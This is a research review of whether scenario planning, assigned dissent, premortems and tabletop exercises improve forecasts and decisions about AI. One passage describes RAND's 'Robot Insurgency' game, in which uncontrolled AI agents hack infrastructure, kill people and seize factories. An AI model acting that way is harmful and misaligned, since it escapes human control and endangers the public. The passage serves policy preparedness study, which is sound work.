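Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident. Schoemaker (1993) ran two experiments, reported in *Multiple scenario development*. According to Phadnis and colleagues, business students forecast quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's market share, and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to make 50-year forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that had read none.

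Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker didn't, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. Perhaps a scenario reminds a knowledgeable person of what she has overlooked, but makes a beginner feel she understands the topic. Most people who read scenarios about AI in 2035 are probably closer to the beginners.

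Schoemaker argues that scenarios help by using one bias against another. People tend to be too sure of their forecasts and too easily convinced by detailed stories. A detailed story about an outcome they had ruled out can therefore make them less sure. But this improves their judgment only if the two biases roughly cancel out.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), also working with students, found that using scenarios reduced framing bias. This is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure. The students also said they had made better decisions, but people who have just put effort into a decision might well say that anyway.

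Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) had people forecast demand for a product and decide how much to produce. Some saw only past demand, while others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario. Those who read the scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They seem to have focused on the scenario that fitted the latest figure and discounted the other.

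Giving people two opposed scenarios doesn't ensure that they take both seriously. Suppose demand averages 100 units a month but was 120 last month. If last month was mostly luck, a sensible forecast might be 105. A forecaster who has read a story about a coming boom sees the 120 as the start of it and says 125. She also had a story about a slump, but she ignored it because it didn't fit the latest news. Someone who reads a fast and a slow scenario for AI could do the same, favouring the fast one when an impressive new model comes out and the slow one when the next model disappoints.

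### Experts in three workshops

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, and all three used students. They ran their own studies with executives, transport officials and other experts whom US planning agencies had invited to help decide what to build over the next 30 years. The agencies planned to use the answers, so the experts had a reason to take the exercise seriously.

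Before each workshop, the experts answered questions about investments such as highways, rail lines and ports. Each expert then received one of three or four scenarios to read. Experts with the same scenario discussed it in the morning, divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. In the afternoon, all the groups compared their results. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session, after the afternoon session, or both.

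Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. In the workshop at an ocean port, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after, although 198 of the 285 answers changed in some way. In the workshop at a state transport department, 189 of 343 answers changed, but confidence again did not shift significantly.

In the morning session, each expert used only one scenario, and opinions moved towards what suited it. At the port, 63% of the changed answers about investments that were useful in an expert's scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed answers. For investments that were wasteful in the expert's scenario, 69% of the changed answers became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their answers about half as often as average. A single scenario can therefore pull people towards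 the plan that suits it, even when it is assigned at random, which is a good reason not to give officials only one scenario about AI, however carefully researched.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure and decide later.

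| Strategy | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

This is the best evidence here that scenarios affect readiness, since a flexible plan suits more futures, but it is weaker than it looks. Phadnis and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the drop in the least flexible strategy, using a test that treats all 351 answers as independent. The answers came from only 27 people, and someone who likes flexible plans for ports will often like them for highways too. The experts could also read in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, and this may have hinted at the answer expected in a workshop on uncertainty.

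None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Many answers might have changed even without the scenarios. When students in Herzog and Hertwig's study simply guessed historical dates a second time, they repeated their first answer only about a fifth of the time. A day of discussion with other experts could also have changed minds. Nobody knows yet whether the flexible plans were better, since flexibility has costs too, such as paying more to build later.

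### Whether organisations benefit

Changing minds is useful only if the organisation then acts better. Thomas Scherer of fp21, a think tank that works on US foreign policy, reviewed more than 100 books and articles on ways of anticipating the future. The review, *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, reports strong evidence that training forecasters and using statistical models can improve predictions. It found little evidence beyond anecdotes that foresight, the family of methods that includes scenario planning, adds anything to ordinary planning.

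One study in the review compared how much foresight 70 companies practised in 2008 with how much they needed, then looked at their profits in 2015. Companies whose practice matched their needs had an average profitability of 16%. Those that did one level too little or too much averaged 10%. This might mean the right amount of foresight raises profits, but well-run companies may just be good at both making money and judging how much foresight they need.

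The case studies show mixed results. The US Coast Guard has run scenario exercises since 1998, and some of its early planning helped it adapt quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But 20 years after New Zealand's 1997 health scenarios, participants told researchers that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of farming, 92% of participants said it had helped them build relationships, and 62% said it had led them to do something new, but the researchers found no obvious change in policy.

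According to fp21, many evaluations measure publication counts or participant satisfaction, and some researchers who study corporate foresight also sell it as consultants. One survey of 66 large companies concluded that companies that practise foresight are more likely to use foresight in their strategy, which is nearly circular. But fp21 calls the missing evidence "a yellow light, not a red one", because a method that few people have tested properly may still work.

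Accurate forecasts don't automatically lead to better policy either. A later review of the tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed found virtually no evidence that intelligence reports used even the most accurate forecasts. Scenario planners can fairly reply that a rougher method that officials use could do more good than a precise one they ignore, but they would need to show that officials do use it. In the Dutch provinces and cities covered in fp21's review, researchers struggled to find any connection between foresight exercises and later policy.

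### Four ways scenarios can mislead

Shell's success in 1973 is the most famous argument for scenario planning, but such success stories are weak evidence. If 38% of the Fortune 1000 used scenarios, that is 380 companies. Suppose each had a 2% chance of writing, by luck, a scenario that resembled the next big surprise. Seven or eight would then have an impressive success to report, and the other 370 or so would have little reason to publish their scenarios. Even Shell's experience may be less impressive than its reputation. The encyclopedia article *Scenario planning* suggests that the approach may have had more impact outside the company than within it.

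A second problem is that readers confuse plausibility with probability. A planner who calls four futures plausible means only that each could happen, but a reader may think each has about a 25% chance. Some guides to scenario planning encourage this confusion by advising planners to choose scenarios that are about equally likely. But extreme scenarios for AI are useful partly because they prepare people for unlikely dangers, and planners who followed this advice would leave those dangers out.

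Planners find it hard to keep likelihood out of their conclusions. CFG considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it, so that readers would concentrate on what each future would involve. Yet one of the key takeaways in *The future of AI* is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". This is an important forecast, but no one can score it without a probability. It would have been better to estimate the chance of a non-disruptive future and explain the estimate.

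When a set contains three scenarios called slow, medium and fast, people tend to treat the medium one as the forecast and the others as its margin of error, even though the planner may have included the medium one only to fill the gap. Four scenarios have no obvious middle, which is one reason grids are popular. But people can then make the opposite mistake and neglect moderate futures, because a grid of extremes doesn't describe any. A planner could instead include a moderate future and state how likely she thinks it is.

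The remaining criticism is that someone has to choose two axes before knowing which uncertainties matter most to the decision. RAND researchers developed a method called robust decision making that reverses this order. They use a computer model to test policies in many futures, then look for the conditions in which each policy fails. One early study, which fp21 describes, combined 30 uncertain inputs into 1,611 futures to compare policies on greenhouse gases. A carbon tax was always better than none. The analysis also identified the two uncertainties that mattered for clean technology subsidies, which were worthwhile except when climate change did little damage and the technology spread easily.

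This would be a better way to choose the axes for AI if there were a good model of how AI affects society. Sarma and colleagues say that no model with validated parameters yet connects AI capabilities to economic outcomes. A computer could still generate thousands of futures, but the results would depend on guesses about the relationships in dispute.

### Preparing for the future without predicting it

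Scenario planners usually answer most of these criticisms by saying that they aren't trying to predict anything. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a catalogue of scenario techniques, bases the practice on two principles. The first is that people who don't think deeply and creatively about the future risk being surprised and unprepared. The second is that, because the future is uncertain, people must prepare for several plausible futures, not just the one they expect.

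The claim that scenarios prepare people is a fair answer to someone who wants to score them like forecasts, just as a fire drill isn't a failure if there is no fire. But it is a claim about cause and effect. If it is true, organisations that use scenarios should respond better to surprises than similar organisations that don't. fp21 reports that some people in the field dislike the word "prediction" so much that they discourage even theorising about what foresight achieves. That goes too far, because preparation is only useful if it improves how people respond.

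A proper test could use simulated crises. Researchers would randomly assign teams of officials to spend a day on opposed scenarios, forecasting, or ordinary planning. Weeks later, each team would face a surprise about AI, and judges who didn't know how the team had prepared would rate its response. Only some of the surprises should resemble one of the scenarios. If the scenario teams did better only on those, the benefit would come from having guessed the right future. If they also did better on the unfamiliar surprises, the exercise would have made them more adaptable, which is the more valuable effect that planners promise.

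Such a test would be large but possible. If half the teams normally respond well and scenarios raise that share to 65%, each group would need about 170 teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also measure how long the work takes, since fp21 cites an estimate from the Canadian government's foresight centre that a study of a complex issue takes 2 to 12 months. They should compare the teams' probability estimates from before and after the exercise, in case the scenarios have inflated them.

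The workshops on infrastructure provide a little of this evidence, because they measured what experts wanted to do as well as what they believed. Another study in fp21's review found that decision-makers were more likely to avoid the worst outcomes when an analysis emphasised worst cases instead of the most likely ones. Both results support the idea that scenarios affect choices, although neither study involved a real surprise.

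### How policy groups build AI scenarios

Most AI scenario sets for policymakers use more than two drivers. CFG started in August 2024 with 25 drivers, including public backlash, a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan. It narrowed these to nine that were important to policy and as independent of each other as possible. It then defined each one strictly enough that it could be judged true or false. For example, AI counts as having automated AI research if it can make the whole research process at least three times as fast.

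Nine yes-or-no drivers produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG looked at the drivers in pairs and threes, discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten broad stories. This technique is called morphological analysis, and CFG says an earlier set of British government scenarios for 2030 also used it.

Which combinations CFG discarded matters more than how many it started with. It ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China unless AI has already automated AI research, and that rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments could start racing because they expect such a breakthrough, before anyone has achieved it. CFG also decided that, without an international agreement, one developer couldn't be a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.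 That seems to overlook the possibility that the leading developer is Chinese. CFG also left out a future with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and not because that future was unlikely. That may be sensible for finding dangers, but readers who see only the published stories could conclude that open models always lead to disaster.

CFG asked 20 outside experts to look for mistakes like these. It had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after hearing objections it added an ending in which rivalry continues for years without war. CFG left industry out of the group to avoid commercial influence, but the experts included two members of the project behind *AI 2027*, as well as people from RAND and Convergence Analysis. CFG also met regularly with other groups that were writing AI scenarios. So when several scenario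 sets present the same future as plausible, the agreement may come from shared discussions rather than independent judgment.

The stories also contain claims about particular dates. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, software teams routinely use coding agents by mid-2026, and by the end of the year a shortage of data and investment has nearly halted progress. The evidence Sarma and colleagues described in early 2026 fits the first claim better than the second. They cite reports that AI tools make programmers substantially more productive, but they also count four major new models from leading laboratories within 25 days in late 2025 and put big technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year. Officials who use the scenario should check its dates against evidence like this.

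The OECD's four classes of scenario are simpler, since they differ mainly in how fast AI progresses. That makes them easy to remember and compare, but anyone interested in adoption or control has to add those separately. Neither the OECD's set nor the richer one from the Government Office for Science includes probabilities, so they can help an official find a policy's weak points but not decide how much to spend on fixing them.

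Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND study by Chessen and Chowdhury that compares futures with AGI by features such as how concentrated ownership is, how much power governments have over AI, and how fast its abilities grow. In crisis exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This suggests that scenario writers should state exactly what AI can do and when. Otherwise, officials who seem to disagree about policy may just be assuming different capabilities or timelines.

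### What is missing from AI scenario analysis

Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND has "scenario analysis" in its title but describes scenario methods only briefly, in an appendix. Most of its criticism is about forecasts and the models behind them. Many of the same problems affect scenarios, because scenario writers often take their dates and growth rates from those models. CFG, for example, used a projection from the *AI 2027* project as an upper limit on the computing power that companies could use to train AI.

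Small teams build the influential AI forecasting models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors in the code. Sarma and colleagues want outside teams to rebuild the models, list their assumptions side by side, and write scenarios in which their predictions fail. The last idea would be a good use of opposed scenarios because each one would challenge a specific prediction. For example, a team could take a model that predicts AGI in 2033 and describe the most believable world in which AGI arrives in 2053.

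Definitions are another problem. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A scenario writer who takes a date from one question and applies it to the other could be wrong by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing between when a capability first exists, when organisations start using it, and when it begins to change society.

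The review itself mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue, though perhaps at different speeds. It mentions a long stagnation but doesn't develop it as a scenario. That is understandable in a review about AGI, but an official who wants to test a policy against a wide range of futures needs a stagnation scenario too. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND's researchers then checked and revised it. The researchers saw no sign that the models' errors favoured one conclusion, but they stayed alert to blind spots that different models might share.

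Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose actions that are useful in many futures, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider other actions. Possible triggers include AI completing software projects lasting several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. But they don't want governments to commit to automatic responses, because AI has already passed professional exams and other apparent milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

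They also admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time. Robust strategies in general have this problem. The labour ministry's benefits law scored well in all four futures, but only assuming parliament would pass it before the layoffs began. Scenario planners should therefore consider how long each plan takes to carry out, as well as whether it would work.

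## Assigning people to argue the other side

People who read two opposed scenarios may take only one of them seriously, as forecasters did when they read about a boom and a slump in demand. Some people also can't argue against themselves when asked, like the volunteers in Koriat and colleagues' experiment who wrote mostly supporting reasons. An organisation can try to avoid both problems by assigning someone to argue the neglected side.

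### Four ways to assign opposition

Suppose a group of forecasters gives an 80% chance that AI will replace most clerical work by 2035. They assume that AI will keep improving at its recent pace, that companies will trust it with their records, and that doing so will be legal. Four procedures could test this forecast, and they differ in what people have to produce.

In devil's advocacy, one member of a group criticizes the group's forecast without having to say what will happen instead. The group writes down its forecast and assumptions, and the advocate challenges each assumption, for example by pointing out that a bank is liable for its AI's mistakes. The group then answers the objection or changes the forecast, and the advocate continues until she has no serious objections left.

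In dialectical inquiry, a second team produces a rival forecast by reversing the first team's assumptions, so that progress slows, companies distrust AI and the law gets stricter. It works out what 2035 would look like in that case and estimates the chance that most clerks would lose their jobs, perhaps 10%. The two teams then debate, decide which assumptions to keep, and build a new forecast from those. Of the four procedures, this is the closest to holding opposed scenarios.

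A red team and a blue team each make the best case they can for an assigned conclusion. The format comes from military exercises in which the red team plays the enemy. In a debate about AI, the blue team might argue that AI will replace most clerks, and the red team would argue that it won't, using the same evidence. A third group that argued for neither side would hear both cases and estimate the probability.

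In a premortem, people assume that a failure has happened and explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends the exercise for projects, so that people with doubts feel safe voicing them. To use it on the forecast, the group's leader announces that it is 2035, most clerks still have their jobs, and the forecast was badly wrong, so nobody has to argue that it was. Everyone writes down reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the leader, until all the reasons are listed. The leader uses the list to revise the forecast.

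### Attacking a plan or building a rival one

The best-known comparison of the first two procedures is a laboratory study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in which groups recommended a strategy for a business. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than groups that sought consensus. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to work together again. The study relied on judges' ratings of quality and could not measure accuracy, since there was no outcome to compare the recommendations with.

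A later analysis, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups with assigned conflict did better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This is a fairly weak test, because a group can pass it by listening to its best member.

It is unclear whether a rival plan is worth the extra work. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. This time the groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

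Schwenk combined the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). The experiments measured "better" in several ways. Many of the early ones measured accuracy, using a task in which people learn to predict a quantity from several imperfect clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the findings from this and other tasks equivocal, and their own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material could matter. So the evidence is fairly good that assigned criticism leads to plans that judges rate more highly, but much weaker that it makes predictions more accurate.

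### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

Everybody knows that a devil's advocate may not believe what she says. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on whether this matters. Each participant discussed how much compensation somebody should get, and learned that two other people agreed with her that it should be low. In some groups a third person argued for a high amount, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

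Nemeth and colleagues' follow-up measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. It compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. The group knew that one of them agreed with the position he was defending and that another disagreed with it, but didn't know the third's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

The first comparison is the most surprising, because the devil's advocate believed what he was saying. The assignment alone seems to have weakened his influence, perhaps because people more easily dismiss an objection that someone was told to make. A group that expects AI to replace most clerks should therefore invite a real sceptic to speak for herself, without introducing her as the devil's advocate. But Nemeth and colleagues did not test whether sincere dissent made predictions more accurate.

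### Team A and Team B

Sincere opponents can also make a forecast worse. In 1976 some critics of the CIA thought it was underestimating the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, then its director, let panels of outside experts see the agency's secret evidence and write their own estimates. The CIA's analysts became known as Team A and the outsiders as Team B. The most influential panel studied Soviet intentions under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian. The organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agency did.

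The panel accused the CIA of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. This was a reasonable criticism, and the panel's defenders still credit it. But the panel's own forecasts were poor. It suggested that the Soviet Union could have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound. Instead of lowering its estimate, it suggested that they might already have deployed such a system in secret. The panel was treating both the presence and the absence of evidence as signs of danger, so no finding could have reassured it.

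In 1989 the CIA reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that it had regularly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Averaging an estimate that is already too high with an even higher rival estimate makes it less accurate.

Nobody in 1976 could be sure which way the CIA was wrong, which was a good reason to appoint more than one opposing team. A third team, of people who thought the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked, would have covered the other possibility. A government that wants to challenge its AI forecasts faces the same choice. If all its outside critics expect AI to transform the economy by 2030, they will find where the official forecast is too cautious but probably miss where it is too bold.

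### What premortems change

There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. Klein's article cites one study, from 1989, as showing that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study gave about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

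Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods, and measured their confidence in the plan. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed, which is called a premortem, lowered confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. The students then suggested ways to fix the plan, and confidence recovered most among those who had done the premortem. That makes sense if the fixes were good, but we can't tell from the study whether they were, or how confident the students should have been in the first place.

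The drop in confidence seems to come from imagining failure, not just from imagining the future. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups did no better or worse than people working alone, so a forecaster can probably do a premortem without a group.

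One experiment came close to measuring accuracy. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose study Collins also describes, divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project that had run into an unforeseen problem. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that experts rated as both creative and plausible, and they were more likely to identify the problem that had actually occurred. This is encouraging, but the study scored lists of risks, and a team can list the right danger without knowing how probable it is.

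Lowering people's confidence doesn't always change what they do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) summarises studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered participants' confidence but made them blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck. They were no more likely to take action to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, which listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure each. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, but few teams simplified their games.

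A forecaster who does a premortem on her 80% forecast could make the same mistake. If she blames the failure on a war over Taiwan, which nobody could have predicted, she has no reason to doubt how she thinks about AI. A more useful explanation is "I assumed that companies would trust a system that makes one serious mistake in a thousand", because she can check that assumption now.

Governments have further reasons for caution. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that news of a premortem can leak and undermine support for a strategy, and that officials can use one to water down or delay a plan. So they ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That protects the participants, but it also means nobody can later compare the failures they imagined with what happened.

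### Structured techniques in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have gone further than most organisations in making people consider the other side. After the September 11, 2001 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the US Congress required analysts to use structured techniques, set procedures meant to counter bias. In one of the most popular, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list all the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. They score how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. They then add up only the negative scores and choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

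This rule can produce strange results. Suppose that four facts about AI strongly support rapid progress and a fifth strongly contradicts it, so that rapid progress scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Slow progress scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The technique counts only the negative scores, so it favours slow progress by −1 to −2. It also has no step for base rates, so a hypothesis that was very unlikely to begin with starts level with the others.

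Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half of them, chosen at random, were trained in it for half a day and then used it. They all had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues, such as his age and the languages he spoke. If the clues are independent, the correct probabilities are 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities the same analysts gave.

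| | Used the technique | Used no set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error of each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

The technique did not make analysts more accurate. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, but both favour the analysts who didn't use it. The second row is more worrying. Someone who uses all 12 clues correctly but ignores the tribes' sizes will conclude that the man is most likely an Acanda, with a probability of 36%, although only one person in 20 is. An analyst who ignored the clues and just repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an average error of 9.5 points, less than half that of either group.

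Analysts who used the technique were much better at judging which clues were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. But this didn't help them, because they had no good way to turn what they had noticed into a probability. Also, only 5 of the 25 followed the technique's requirement to base their choice purely on the evidence against each tribe.

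Simple arithmetic worked better than training. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them total 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, and averaging everyone's adjusted probabilities reduced it to 9.

Dhami and colleagues expect the technique to do even worse on real problems, where the evidence is messy and sometimes deliberately misleading. They may be right, but their task didn't test whether the technique helps analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise miss, as it is supposed to. The instructions listed all four tribes, and everyone in the untrained group considered all of them. Analysts thinking about AI in 2035 have no such list. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using the grid to estimate probabilities,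 but weak evidence against using it to avoid overlooking possible futures.

In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a paper for RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that agencies keep existing methods such as red-team analysis and scenario planning, and add forecasting with probabilities and carefully worded questions. According to a National Academies volume, Mellers goes further and thinks agencies won't be able to tell which of their techniques are useful without a numerical measure of accuracy.

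Red-teaming and forecast scoring could be combined. Suppose the blue team gives an event an 80% chance, the red team attacks the forecast, and the blue team lowers it to 65%. If the event happens, the blue team's Brier score worsens from 0.08 to 0.245. If it doesn't, the score improves from 1.28 to 0.845. Lowering the forecast improves the score on average if such events happen less than 72.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. One event can't show whether they do, but an agency that recorded both forecasts for a few hundred questions would learn whether its red teams made forecasts better or only less confident. Recording a forecast before and after each attack takes almost no effort, so agencies have little reason not to do it.

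### Playing out an AI crisis

In tabletop exercises about AI, people have to act inside an imagined future. RAND's "Day After AGI" series is one of the largest such efforts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", with 50 participants in total. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the president's top national security officials, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

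In the first turn, an unknown attacker has hacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. The participants had to keep several explanations in mind, and these called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in an international coalition. If AI agents were acting on their own, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

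In the second turn, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories. All four groups now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before such a crisis began. But in two groups, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

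The participants' advice changed because the facts in the game changed, so the new advice doesn't show that they changed their minds about the real world. Smith and colleagues list the questions that participants wanted answered and the capabilities and plans they wished the government had. Imagining an event often makes it seem more likely, but Smith and colleagues report no probabilities and no survey of beliefs before and after the game, so nobody knows whether playing out an AI takeover had this effect.

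The exercises are better at revealing why people disagree. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already succeeded and asks the government for support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an agreement with China. Their advice also depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. An official who has seen how much depends on these judgments knows what to ask her experts, but she can't learn who is right from two hours of discussion.

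Nobody has scored these exercises for accuracy, partly because they weren't designed for that. Girven, who works on the series, writes that its goal is "not prediction but preparedness". The participants' advice also can't be scored, because an imaginary crisis has no real outcome to check it against, and a real crisis would differ in too many details to test it well. A participant who suspected rogue AI in the first turn of "Robot Insurgency" was right, but only because the story was written that way.

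Running more exercises doesn't solve this problem. By October 2025 the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs of another scenario, about a virus designed with AI, that involved 119 people. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. These exercises produce a rich record of what people want in a crisis, and a request that comes up in every group is probably worth considering. But the groups all respond to stories from the same small team, so their agreement partly reflects what the writers chose to include. In "Robot Insurgency", for example, participants wanted a faster way to find out who was behind an attack, which is unsurprising because the first turn withheld that information.

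Smith and colleagues plan more informative runs, in which some participants face the same crisis but can already trace the attack quickly. Comparing their decisions with those of earlier groups would show whether quick tracing makes a difference, provided the organisers assign people at random and change nothing else in the story.

Organisers could measure changes in belief much more easily, with a short survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a survey from a talk and discussion at Harvard about whether advanced AI will wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and people became more confident in their answers. The survey shows that a single event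 can change people's estimates a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the new estimates are more accurate.

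## What happens when people with opposed forecasts of AI risk debate

People who sincerely hold a view usually know the evidence for it better than people who were told to argue it. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who sincerely disagree about whether AI will wipe out humanity, and recorded their forecasts before and after long discussions. Both times, the two sides were still far apart at the end.

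### The persuasion tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Without the second incentive, competitors might have kept their best arguments to themselves.

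Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much smaller. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

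### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
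| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. A forecast of 24.6% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1.14, and a forecast of 9.7% gets 1.63. Both scores are worse than the 0.5 that a forecast of 50% gets.

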